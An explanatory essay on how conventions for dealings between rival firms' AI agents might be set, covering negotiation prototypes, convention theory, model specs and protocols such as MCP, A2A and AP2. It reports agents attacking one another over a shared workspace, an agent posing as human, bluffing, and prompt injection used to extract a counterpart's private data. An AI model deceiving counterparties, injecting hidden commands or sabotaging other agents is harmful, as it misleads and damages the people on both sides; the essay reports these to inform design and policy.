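# Who sets the behavioural conventions that AI agents from competing firms follow

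## What a behavioural convention is and why rival firms' agents need shared ones

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Competing companies build these agents, and their customers now use them in settings where one firm's agent buys from another's, hands it a task, or finds it already working on the same files. The agents then need shared behavioural conventions, which are rules for acting towards others that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow them too. Few such conventions exist yet, and people disagree about whether developers, the industry groups that publish protocols, standards bodies or governments should set them.

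Dealings between AI agents are becoming more common. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, while the companies using them are still deciding how much authority to give the software. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls it plausible that dealings between agents will eventually outnumber those involving people.

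### A purchase between two agents

*When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype of such a deal, built by a working group of the MACH Alliance, an association of business-software companies. A fictional retailer is 100 tents short. Its buying agent may pay up to $94 a tent and must keep that ceiling secret. Four suppliers, each with its own agent, advertise the tents. The buying agent finds the suppliers in a directory, checks their credentials, negotiates simultaneously with all that pass, picks one and pays. In the standard run, it buys from one supplier, Cascade, at $91.68 because the final offer from another, Summit, is higher, at $92.24.

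For that to work, the two sides have to agree on much more than the price, including how agents identify themselves. The prototype's buyer deals only with agents that hold a signed credential showing that they may make commitments for their employer, so it never messages the supplier with the lowest advertised prices, whose credential fails the check. Whether an agent must also disclose that it is an AI is a separate question, and even agents from one company handle it differently. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings over an office chat system. One agent wrote that it was Claude, shopping for a gift for itself. Another excused a late reply by mentioning a move to a new home, which Anthropic suspects came from Claude playing the part of a human online.

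An agent should act on its principal's instructions, but text from the other side passes through the same language model. A supplier's product description can therefore carry a hidden command, a trick called prompt injection. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and that one agent used prompt injection to try to get private information out of its counterpart. Agents cannot simply ignore every request from the other side, since a seller has good reason to ask for a delivery address or a deposit, so somebody has to decide what separates a request from an order.

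May an agent bluff? An agent that keeps its price ceiling secret is only withholding information, which most people accept in a bargain. The prototype's buyer also presses each supplier by quoting a competitor's current price. That price is real, but the buyer could send the same message with an invented one. Anthropic seems unsure where to set the limits. According to Colliander, who draws on the Financial Times, the company has been asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable, and it is weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

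The point at which an offer becomes binding can affect the price a buyer pays. If the prototype's buyer could accept any offer as soon as it fell within its limits, the order would go to whichever supplier's agent replied fastest, often at a higher price, and nothing would flag the problem. So the working group made the buyer wait for every supplier's final answer before accepting an offer. This rule works only if the buyer and suppliers mean the same thing by "final" and the suppliers keep their offers open while the buyer waits.

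Agents can also interfere with each other without trading anything. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put three Claude agents into one software project with incompatible instructions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports that each was told to convert a Python system into a different programming language, and that they ended up attacking one another over the workspace. A rule about who yields, even one as simple as first come, first served, might have prevented the conflict.

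Lastly, the other side needs to know when an agent must call in a human. In the tent prototype, an offer outside the buyer's limits waits for a person, and no payment above $9,100 moves without approval. Between 53% and 64% of the runs where a language model did the reasoning stopped at that point. The agents in Project Deal closed their bargains without human sign-off, which Anthropic does not recommend for real use. A seller that receives a "yes" cannot tell from the word alone which of these arrangements applies. According to Colliander, Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's mandate and the rules it must follow.

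Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, would add who judges a breach and what consequences the offender faces. They describe agents across the open internet that each serve their own user, with no shared norms and no way to resolve disputes, and they do not consider this a society.

### Why a shared message format is not enough

A message format is the agreed form in which systems exchange data. It specifies how to send an offer, but not how to bargain fairly. A protocol is a published set of rules for exchanging messages between systems, and it sometimes includes duties of conduct. Definitions vary. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data, which is close to a message format. It also cites an older description by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge,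 "rules of encounter", which is much closer to rules of conduct.

The tent prototype illustrates the gap. It uses A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google began in 2025 so that agents can find each other and delegate tasks. In the prototype, A2A only carries messages between different companies' agents. The working group had to add separate specifications for finding suppliers, proving authority, bargaining and paying. The bargaining specification was a draft that carried a warning against production use.

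Now suppose Cascade's agent sends the retailer's agent a correctly formatted offer of 100 tents at $91.68. The retailer's agent treats the offer as binding until the end of the day and turns Summit away. But Cascade's developer built its agent to treat a stated price as an invitation to keep negotiating, and an hour later it sells the tents to another buyer, leaving the retailer with none. Both agents read the message correctly, and every signature was valid. The sale failed because the agents shared a message format but no convention about what an offer commits the seller to.

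Agents can also strike deals without a preset negotiation protocol. Those in Project Deal used only ordinary English and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, but they all ran on Claude models. Agents with the same training probably share many habits before they meet, including what they treat as an offer or an agreement. Agents from rival firms cannot rely on shared habits, which is the main reason conventions are a bigger problem between companies than within one.

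No one can rely on the people the agents represent to complain about a poor convention, either. Anthropic also ran versions of its market in which some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, at a median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically whichever model represented them. If people miss a disadvantage of that size, a poor convention could cost them money for a long time before anyone objected.

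### Lewis's account of convention

The standard analysis of convention comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it, together with the work that followed, as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis started from the coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by matching what the others do. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold:

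1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all should conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if the others had followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. Nobody has a reason to switch to the left on their own, and everyone driving on the left would have worked equally well.

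A convention in Lewis's sense sustains itself, because each party has a reason to conform as long as the others do. It can also arise without any agreement. David Hume, whose ideas Lewis built on, gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, describing conventions as shared regularities that allow coordination without central control.

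Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Margaret Gilbert objected that people can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even when few still send them, and that a convention concerns what people should do as well as what they do. Lewis had already answered the second objection by arguing that once others expect and prefer that you conform, they will tend to reproach or distrust you if you don't, so conventions usually become norms. Tyler Burge argued that the parties need not know of any alternative. This fits software well, since an agent may follow a habit from its training without anything in it that corresponds to considering another rule. The developer who wrote the agent's instructions, rather than the agent itself, may also hold the expectation about other agents. The looser definition at the start of this section allows for such cases.

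### When each side prefers a different rule

In a pure coordination game, any shared rule will do because neither side prefers one over another. For example, two agents may need to settle which of them sends the closing confirmation. The deal stalls if both wait for the other to send it, or if both send it and then wait for a reply.

The binding force of an offer is harder, because the two sides want different rules. Under a firm-offer rule a stated price binds the seller for a fixed time, which lets the buyer shop around. Under a confirmation rule nothing binds until both sides confirm, which lets the seller withdraw if a better customer turns up. Say that a deal under the firm-offer rule is worth 2 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, that the confirmation rule reverses those figures, and that a mismatch is worth nothing to either. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

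| | Seller's agent acts on firm offers | Seller's agent acts on confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent acts on firm offers** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer's agent acts on confirmation** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Either rule is stable once both sides follow it, since a side that departs from it alone drops to 0. Without a convention, neither side knows which rule the other will follow. Game theorists model this with a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that make the other side's two options equally good. If the seller acts on firm offers with probability *q*, the buyer expects 2*q* from the firm-offer rule and 1 − *q* from the confirmation rule, and these are equal when *q* is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the buyer acts on firm offers with probability 2/3.

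The two agents therefore both choose firm offers with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both choose confirmation with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they match only 4 times in 9. The buyer's expected payoff is 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and the seller's is the same. Each side would get 1 under the rule it likes less. Real agents do not randomise in these exact proportions, and the figures are only an illustration, but they show why a firm might accept a rival's rule rather than have no shared rule.

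A fairer solution would be for both agents to look at the same coin toss and follow the firm-offer rule on heads and the confirmation rule on tails. They would then always match, and each would average 3/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such arrangements to a traffic light, which signals whose turn it is to go. But someone has to set up the shared signal, and the agents have to expect each other to follow it.

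How much rival firms disagree over the rule will depend on whether their agents usually buy or sell. A company whose agents do both equally often averages 3/2 under either rule, so it has little reason to oppose either one. A shopping assistant's developer and a large retailer have plenty of reason to disagree, because the developer's agents mostly buy and the retailer's mostly sell.

Some of the matters that agents must settle are not coordination games. Bluffing can be advantageous whether or not the other side is honest, so a rule against it is not self-enforcing in the way that a rule to drive on the right is. The economist Robert Sugden holds that conventions of reciprocity can still develop among parties who deal with each other repeatedly, but an agent that meets a stranger only once has no future dealings to protect. It is uncertain how strong the temptation to bluff is. In a September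 2026 experiment that Colliander describes, 201 Anthropic employees swapped books through agents. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and half were told to make sure that everyone else got a book they liked too. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from the cheapest model to a stronger one improved results by six times as much. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping for restraint, but the experiment tested toughness more than lying, and only among one company's models.

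Sugden has a different solution for contested resources, in which whoever already holds the resource stands firm and the newcomer gives way. If both would lose more by fighting than by yielding, neither gains by breaking this rule while the other follows it. The rule still falls outside Lewis's definition of a convention, because each party would prefer that the other always gave way.

### The four candidate rule-makers

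There are four views on who should set these conventions. The first is that each developer should write rules of conduct for its own agents and let common habits form as the agents interact. The second is that companies should publish protocols for others to adopt, such as A2A or MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic started in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. The third is that standards bodies should write technical rules through a fixed procedure open to many parties, as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does for most internet protocols. The fourth is that governments should set rules that bind every firm, including those that never agreed to them.

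The boundaries between these are blurred. Bucknall and colleagues class the IETF as a consortium, alongside the industry foundation that now houses MCP, and reserve "formal" for bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. They also note that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a United States government agency, has started an initiative on standards for agents.

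Supporters of the four views disagree about facts as much as principles. Those who trust developers expect agents left to themselves to settle on tolerable rules, while their critics expect rules that are arbitrary or favour the strong. People who would let the market choose a protocol quickly must believe that users can abandon a poor choice later, even though no one gains by being the only one to leave a common rule. Any plan for rivals to agree on conduct must also comply with competition law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A common rule on when an offer binds is far easier to defend under that law than one on how hard to bargain. The case for government rests largely on doubt about whether firms will keep a voluntary rule once breaking it becomes profitable.

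## The case for leaving it to each developer and to the agents

Each developer now decides how its agents treat strangers, usually in a document that it can rewrite at any time. Leading developers around the world have begun to publish these documents, which *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls model specifications, or model specs. Some people would keep roughly this arrangement and trust that conventions that work will spread without anyone imposing them.

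### What developers tell their agents about strangers

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Claude's principals from everyone else who may appear in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. An AI that bargains for some other person is a "non-principal agent". Claude should be courteous to it if it is courteous in return, need not follow its instructions, and may treat it with suspicion once it clearly turns adversarial. When negotiating with a human, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to bring the same values to AI systems in the same roles, so the duty presumably covers a rival's agent too.

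OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Its core is a framework for deciding which instructions apply, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) gives the order as OpenAI, the developer, the user, the guidelines and, last, "untrusted text", which would normally include a message from somebody else's agent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found this ranking essentially unchanged from the old version. The first Spec, of May 2024, already had a rule, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, that instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs are information and not commands. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI has since made an exception, which lets a model treat a tool's output as authoritative when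 that matches what the user wants and prevents errors.

Several changes in OpenAI's 2026 revision of its Model Spec affect how its models deal with strangers. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk and tells its GPT models not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. They must also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless they are explicitly told otherwise. A GPT agent should therefore not become careless because a seller says an order is "only a test". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also made following relevant social norms a default.

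| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions from the other side's agent** | Information to weigh, with no duty to obey | No authority by default; a tool's output can gain some if this fits the user's intent |
| **Attitude to the other side** | Courtesy if returned, suspicion once the other agent turns adversarial | Alert to third-party manipulation |
| **Honesty** | Honest towards the other side without representing its interests | Truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
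| **Delegation** | A Claude agent that hands out work acts as operator or user to the Claude agent that receives it | No delegating to get round a restriction |
| **Cases no rule covers** | Judgment based on good values | Judgment that stays faithful to human intent |

The two companies largely agree about whose instructions count, and two agents that refuse each other's orders can still trade. It is less clear who counts as a stranger. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat a party according to its role in the conversation, regardless of what kind of entity it is. Suppose a shop uses Claude as its sales clerk and a customer's GPT agent opens a chat. The GPT agent is in the role of a user, so Claude should help it and trust it about as much as it would an adult member of the public. If the shop instead sends Claude out to bargain, the same GPT agent becomes a non-principal, to which Claude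 owes courtesy but no help. The GPT agent would probably treat Claude's messages as untrusted text in both cases. How far the two agents cooperate may therefore depend on who opened the conversation, which the shop and the customer have probably not considered.

Agents from competing firms could also misread each other's caution. A GPT agent on guard against manipulation might demand proof of authority several times and refuse to explain why. Claude then has to decide whether the GPT agent is being careful or means harm. If Claude decides it means harm and becomes guarded too, the GPT agent has more reason to be wary.

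The phrase "This is my final offer" is also likely to cause trouble. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, quotes the principle that "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". Many human negotiators would consider it a normal bargaining tactic to call an offer final when it isn't, and a developer could reasonably build an agent that takes the same view. Claude might then take the other side's claim literally and abandon a deal that was still possible.

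Other developers have published less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Some may have published one since, given what Kembery and colleagues report. xAI does publish instructions it gives Grok 4 before each chat, but Chan points out that they lack examples and detailed descriptions. Google (2026) describes how the company reviews products before launch and monitors them after release. Electron Libre's *Gemini* (2026) contrasts this procedural approach with Anthropic's constitution. A competitor can learn from Google's report how the company approves a model, but not what a Gemini agent will do when another agent quotes it a price.

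Even a detailed document can leave much of an agent's behaviour hard to predict. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they concede that this makes behaviour somewhat less predictable. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI likewise asks for judgment in situations that instructions don't address, although Mowshowitz still sees rules of action at OpenAI and an emphasis on character at Anthropic. Relying on judgment may well make agents better, but a convention works only if each side can guess what the other will do. Testing helps a little. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Spec, while Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

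### The argument from spontaneous order

Supporters reply that people learn what to expect of each other mainly by dealing with each other. David Hume made the classic case in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that rules of property developed gradually, as people kept discovering how inconvenient it was to break them, and that languages and the use of gold as money developed the same way.

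Robert Sugden's article *Spontaneous Order* (1989) describes a convention from a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person to reach a stretch of shore could gather the driftwood into piles and claim each one by putting two stones on top. Anyone who left a pile for two more high tides lost the right to it. No authority drew up this rule, yet it covers how to claim something, how others can tell and when the claim lapses.

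A central rule-maker might do worse because it lacks local knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no planner can gather it all in one place. For AI agents, a sensible time to hold an offer open might be a day for tents and a fraction of a second for advertising space. The firms in each trade know this, but a committee writing one rule for everybody probably doesn't. In any case, written rules soon fail to give a clear answer. Chan counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in a single version of OpenAI's Spec.

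Hayek also valued voluntary rules because people can break them. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he wrote that someone who thinks a custom is foolish can ignore it, accept the disapproval, and perhaps show others a better way. A seller could, for example, have its agent hold offers open for an hour longer than its competitors do. If buyers' agents come to prefer that seller, others will copy it, and if the seller loses money, it can return to the old rule the next day. A change in the law applies to everyone at once, which leaves no sellers following the old rule for comparison.

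Supporters add that companies could bend an official rule-maker to their own interests. A large retailer that wants to withdraw its offers freely could lobby a standards body for the confirmation rule. Without such a body, the retailer would have to persuade buyers' agents one deal at a time.

This argument fits AI agents less well than it fits villagers, however. The people gathering driftwood each made up their own minds, whereas a great many Claude agents share one constitution written by a few people at Anthropic. Operators can change Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies, and users can adjust it further within the operator's limits. So there is variety to learn from, but most of it comes from the businesses that deploy the agents, and a developer can narrow it at any time. Askell and colleagues already expect to give more detailed guidance for settings in which Claude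 works with other AI models.

### Agents that write their own rules

Some researchers would let the agents work out rules between themselves. Samuele Marro and colleagues designed a system for this, Agora, in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents that have never met start in ordinary language, which can express almost anything but is expensive because a language model has to read every message. If they keep exchanging the same kind of message, one proposes a protocol document, a plain-text description of how such exchanges should go. Once the other agrees, their messages carry a short code, computed from the document's text, to identify the version in use. Each agent can then write an ordinary program to handle the routine messages and use the language model only when something unusual comes up.

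In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language for every exchange. Protocol documents also spread beyond the agents that first wrote them. Hume described conventions growing in this way, but much more slowly.

Marro and colleagues were mostly trying to make communication efficient and flexible. A protocol document can set the layout of an order and leave open when the order becomes binding. The agents could add a clause about that, but they would need a rule they already share to determine when their agreement on the clause takes effect. Agora also depends on some shared rules, since agents must know in advance how to propose a protocol document and how to refer to it. A document from a stranger can also hide a malicious instruction, so a cautious agent can't simply adopt whatever the other side sends.

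Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious proposal in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). It builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people could settle disputes over side effects such as noise or smoke by paying one another. Usually they can't, because it takes too long to find everyone affected, agree on terms and check that people keep to them. Krier thinks personal AI agents could handle most of these tasks. For example, a restaurant that wants to stay open until two in the morning could have its agent negotiate with the agents of forty neighbours and pay more to those who sleep badly, without an official having to guess how much each neighbour values quiet.

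Krier would have government set outer limits in law and enforce the bargains, while developers compete and users choose within those limits. His proposal therefore supports leaving the terms of each deal to agents, but it depends on someone else to define what counts as a deal. It would also favour whoever has the better negotiator. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker models did worse and didn't notice. Bad terms about noise every night would hurt them more than losing a few dollars on a second-hand book.

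### When a population drifts to the worse rule

Sugden never claimed that conventions which arise on their own are the best available, and the economist H. Peyton Young showed how a worse one can prevail. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Young imagined a population whose members meet at random. Each looks at a sample of what others did recently and usually picks the best response to it, but occasionally makes a mistake or tries something new. Young found that if there are two options and mistakes are rare, then in the very long run the population mostly follows the convention that takes more mistakes to dislodge, even if everyone would earn more under the other.

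Suppose that under rule A agents commit goods or money on a single message, and under rule B they confirm every step. Two agents using A save time and get 4 each, and two using B get 3 each. If one uses A and the other uses B, the agent using A gets 0, because it committed before the other agent did, and the agent using B gets 2. When a share *p* of the population uses A, an agent can expect 4*p* from A and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − *p*, from B. A is better only if 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, so more than 60% of the population must already be using it.

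If everyone uses rule A, B becomes the better choice once just over 40% of agents switch to it by mistake at the same time. Going back to A takes simultaneous mistakes by more than 60%. Suppose nine agents each look at what all nine did in the last round, pick the better rule, and do the opposite by accident 5% of the time. Four accidents in one round are enough to move the group from A to B, because the five agents still using A make up less than 60% of the nine. Moving back takes six accidents. In any round, the chance of at least four accidents is about 1 in 1,560, and the chance of at least six is about 1 in 869,000. In the long run, these agents spend 99.8% of their rounds using B, the rule that benefits them less.

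More reliable agents wouldn't solve this. If the error rate falls to 2.5%, rule A lasts about 22,500 rounds on average, but rule B lasts about 52 million. In large populations, a rule can last so long that the starting point matters more than the drift. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that drift is much faster when each member deals mainly with a few neighbours, as a company's purchasing agent might with its regular suppliers.

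The best reply from supporters of self-organisation is that agents can talk before they act, which Young's imaginary agents can't do. An agent that plans to use B gets 3 if the other side also uses B and only 2 if the other side uses A, so it gains nothing by pretending that it will use A. An agent that plans to use A wants the other side to know. Each can therefore believe what the other announces, and a pair that talks first, as Agora's agents do, can use A from the start and get 4 each.

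How much it helps agents to talk first depends on the payoffs. Suppose the payoff for being careful against an agent that commits early is 3.5 instead of 2, because the careful agent can exploit the other's commitment. An agent that plans to be careful then does better if the other commits early, so it has a reason to lie about its plan, and announcements are worth much less. Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990. Talking first should therefore help agents settle procedures, such as who confirms what, but help much less where one side can profit from the other's trust.

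Young's later work is more favourable to spontaneous order in one respect. In *Conventional Contracts* (1998), he found that when two groups repeatedly settle the terms of a contract, the terms that last tend to be efficient and to divide the gains fairly evenly. But in a bargaining model from 1993, the side that knew about more past deals got a better share. A company whose agents take part in millions of negotiations would have that advantage over a small firm whose agent has records of only a few dozen.

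All these models also assume that mistakes and experiments are independent, which is doubtful when one company can update a large share of the agents overnight. In the example, a developer that supplied 45% of the agents could end rule A with a single release, and one that supplied 65% could end rule B the same way. Ending rule B would move everyone to the better rule, but in either case a single company would have made the choice, which is the kind of central decision Hayek argued against.

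## The case for protocols that developers write and users adopt

A developer that runs enough agents can move everyone to a new rule by updating those agents, or it can publish the rule and let other companies decide whether to use it. People who favour publishing usually picture one company releasing a protocol that already works, others adopting it because it saves them effort, and the company then giving it to a foundation that its competitors can join. MCP, written by Anthropic, and A2A, written by Google, both followed this course and now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

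### Why supporters want working software first

At a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the networking company Solo.io discussed how standards should be developed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reports this discussion under the heading "Standards should be built on working implementations". The panel cited MCP as a standard shaped by companies that might otherwise never meet, and credited a neutral foundation where competitors can share what they have learned.

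David Soria Parra of Anthropic, one of MCP's creators, made a similar point in April, saying that the companies that maintain MCP have different customers and learn what the whole industry needs by pooling their experience. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) also quotes Soria Parra as saying that MCP has kept its "very bottoms up" character since joining the foundation.

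One reason to start with working software is that a protocol's faults often appear only in use. The data company Eon put three of its agents behind A2A and found that the messages did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's source for someone else to check it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports three more problems that appeared later, though Eon would choose A2A again. A committee might have foreseen the missing identity, but probably not all the other problems. MCP's maintainers also try to limit the harm from bad ideas. According to the technology site All Things Open, they test new features as optional extensions and move only the durable ones into the core.

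A shared protocol also saves companies money because they have fewer connections to build. PPC Land's *Explaining UCP* (2026) takes an example from Google's engineers in which 50 shopping assistants and 50 retailers need 2,500 connections if each pair has its own. With a shared protocol, each company builds one, for a total of 100. Companies don't need to be ordered to adopt a protocol that saves them this much, even when a competitor wrote it.

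### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

MCP connects an agent's application, the client, to a server that offers tools, such as a stock database or a delivery calculator. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange, which for a retailer's agent checking its stock of tents would go as follows:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines the inputs.
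2. The language model reads the descriptions and picks the stock database.
3. The client sends a call with the tool's name and the inputs, here the tent's product number.
4. The server returns the number in stock or an error. If it needs something else first, such as a username, it asks for that, and the client repeats the call with the answer.
5. The client passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

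Some of MCP's text concerns conduct. A human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients "must" distrust a server's notes about how its tools behave unless they trust the server. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks advice, so a developer with a good reason can give the human no way to refuse and still comply with MCP.

MCP settles little about a sale, as its specification's advice on shopping baskets shows. If a server keeps baskets, the tool's description should state how long they last, for instance 24 hours without activity. The seller chooses the period and writes it in free text for the model to read. Prices may change before the basket expires, and MCP gives the seller no standard way to state whether they will.

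### How one agent gives another a task through A2A

A2A is for communicating with an agent that somebody else runs. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. It first fetches a supplier's agent card, a file at a fixed web address that describes the supplier's agent: its skills, how to reach it and what security it requires. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the card lists the ways to connect in order of preference, and the agent that fetches the card uses the first one it supports.

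The restaurant's agent then sends a message, say a request for 20 kilograms of tomatoes by five o'clock. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task with its own identification number. The task starts as "submitted" and becomes "working". If the supplier has no fresh tomatoes, its agent can suggest tinned ones and change the task to "input required" until the restaurant's agent replies. A similar state covers missing authorisation. While the task is open, the restaurant's agent can keep asking for its status, hold a connection open for updates, or give a web address where the supplier's agent should send them. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and whatever it produced, such as a quote, comes back as an "artifact".

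These states describe the progress of the work but not its commercial meaning. When a task is marked "completed", the restaurant knows that the supplier's agent has finished preparing a quote, but not whether the quote will still stand in an hour.

A2A also assumes that neither side can see the other's model, tools or plans. Rival companies would be unlikely to connect their agents otherwise. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this secrecy makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to decide who is liable. If the tomatoes never arrive, the restaurant has a record of task states but cannot learn from A2A why the supplier's agent promised them.

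### How widely companies have adopted them

MCP spread very quickly. At the April roundtable, the analyst firm RedMonk estimated that it became widely known among developers in 13 weeks, compared with about 13 months for Docker, a popular tool for packaging software. In the 2026 talk *The foundation for agentic AI interoperability*, Nalley put MCP downloads at about 100 million a month. AAIF had 199 member organisations at the time of that talk and 305 on 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

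Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organizations in April, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave "over 150" in late August. Supporting a protocol is not the same as using it, but there is some evidence of use between companies. Huawei made A2A the protocol that its phone assistant, Celia, uses to communicate with agents inside other companies' apps. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Tencent's messaging app WeChat is also connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers through A2A, so that users can ask the assistant to start a call.

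These figures are good evidence that the protocols save work, but weaker evidence that their rules of conduct are good. Downloads include software that a company uses only to connect its own agent to its own database. Even between companies, a buyer of software quickly notices if two systems fail to connect, but may never notice that the rules cost it a few dollars per sale.

### Shopping and payment protocols

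Conduct matters most when agents spend money, and several protocols now cover that, but their names are confusing. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) explains that "ACP" can mean OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the only one of the three for shopping; IBM's Agent Communication Protocol; or the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors.

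| | Begun by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agentic Commerce Protocol** | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | Checkout inside an AI assistant |
| **Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)** | Google, September 2025 | Proof that the shopper authorised a payment |
| **Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)** | Google and five retail companies, January 2026 | Finding products, checkout and following the order |
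| **Agent Pay; Trusted Agent Protocol** | Mastercard; Visa | Recognising approved agents and accepting their card payments |
| **Personal Agent Protocol** | Sierra and Meta, October 2026 | Dealings between personal agents and businesses |

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol alongside a checkout inside ChatGPT. The assistant sends the shop a list of items, the shop replies with the full price, and the shopper confirms. Stripe then supplies a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

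Under UCP, a shop publishes a file on its website listing what its systems can do. The agent's request links to a similar file describing the agent, and the shop works out which functions both support and the newest version they share. In Google's demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop with a 10% discount code, and the shop's system returns a total of $31.50. If the two sides share no functions, the shop's system reports that as a normal outcome of the negotiation. PPC Land describes one safeguard against impostors, which requires an agent to check that each definition comes from the web domain of the organisation named in it, though a claim that passes this check may still be untrustworthy.

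AP2 comes closest to a rule about what an agent may do. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements, so anyone can check who signed them and whether anyone has changed them since. In the version Google first published, when a shopper is present to approve a purchase, the shop and the shopper both sign a cart listing the items and the price. The agent then can't swap an item or pay more without invalidating the signatures. A shopper who will be away signs an instruction in advance. It describes the purchase and can limit the agent to certain shops or products, require that the goods be refundable, and set an expiry date.

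Suppose a shopper signs a mandate for one four-person tent, refundable, for no more than $94 and before Friday. The agent can buy a tent at $91.68. If a seller uses a hidden instruction to trick the agent into paying $120, the shop or payment company that checks the mandate can see that the shopper didn't agree to that price. But the same trick could still make the agent choose a poor tent at $93. A mandate also can't settle what the shopper meant by "suitable for heavy rain", or stop the seller's agent from inventing another interested buyer.

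In the first version of Google's AP2, the shop's signature also guaranteed the items and the price for a limited time, which is a firm-offer rule. A seller like Cascade, in the earlier example of the failed tent sale, could not sign such a cart and then call its price an invitation to keep negotiating. AP2 therefore settled when an offer binds, at least for sales that reach a cart.

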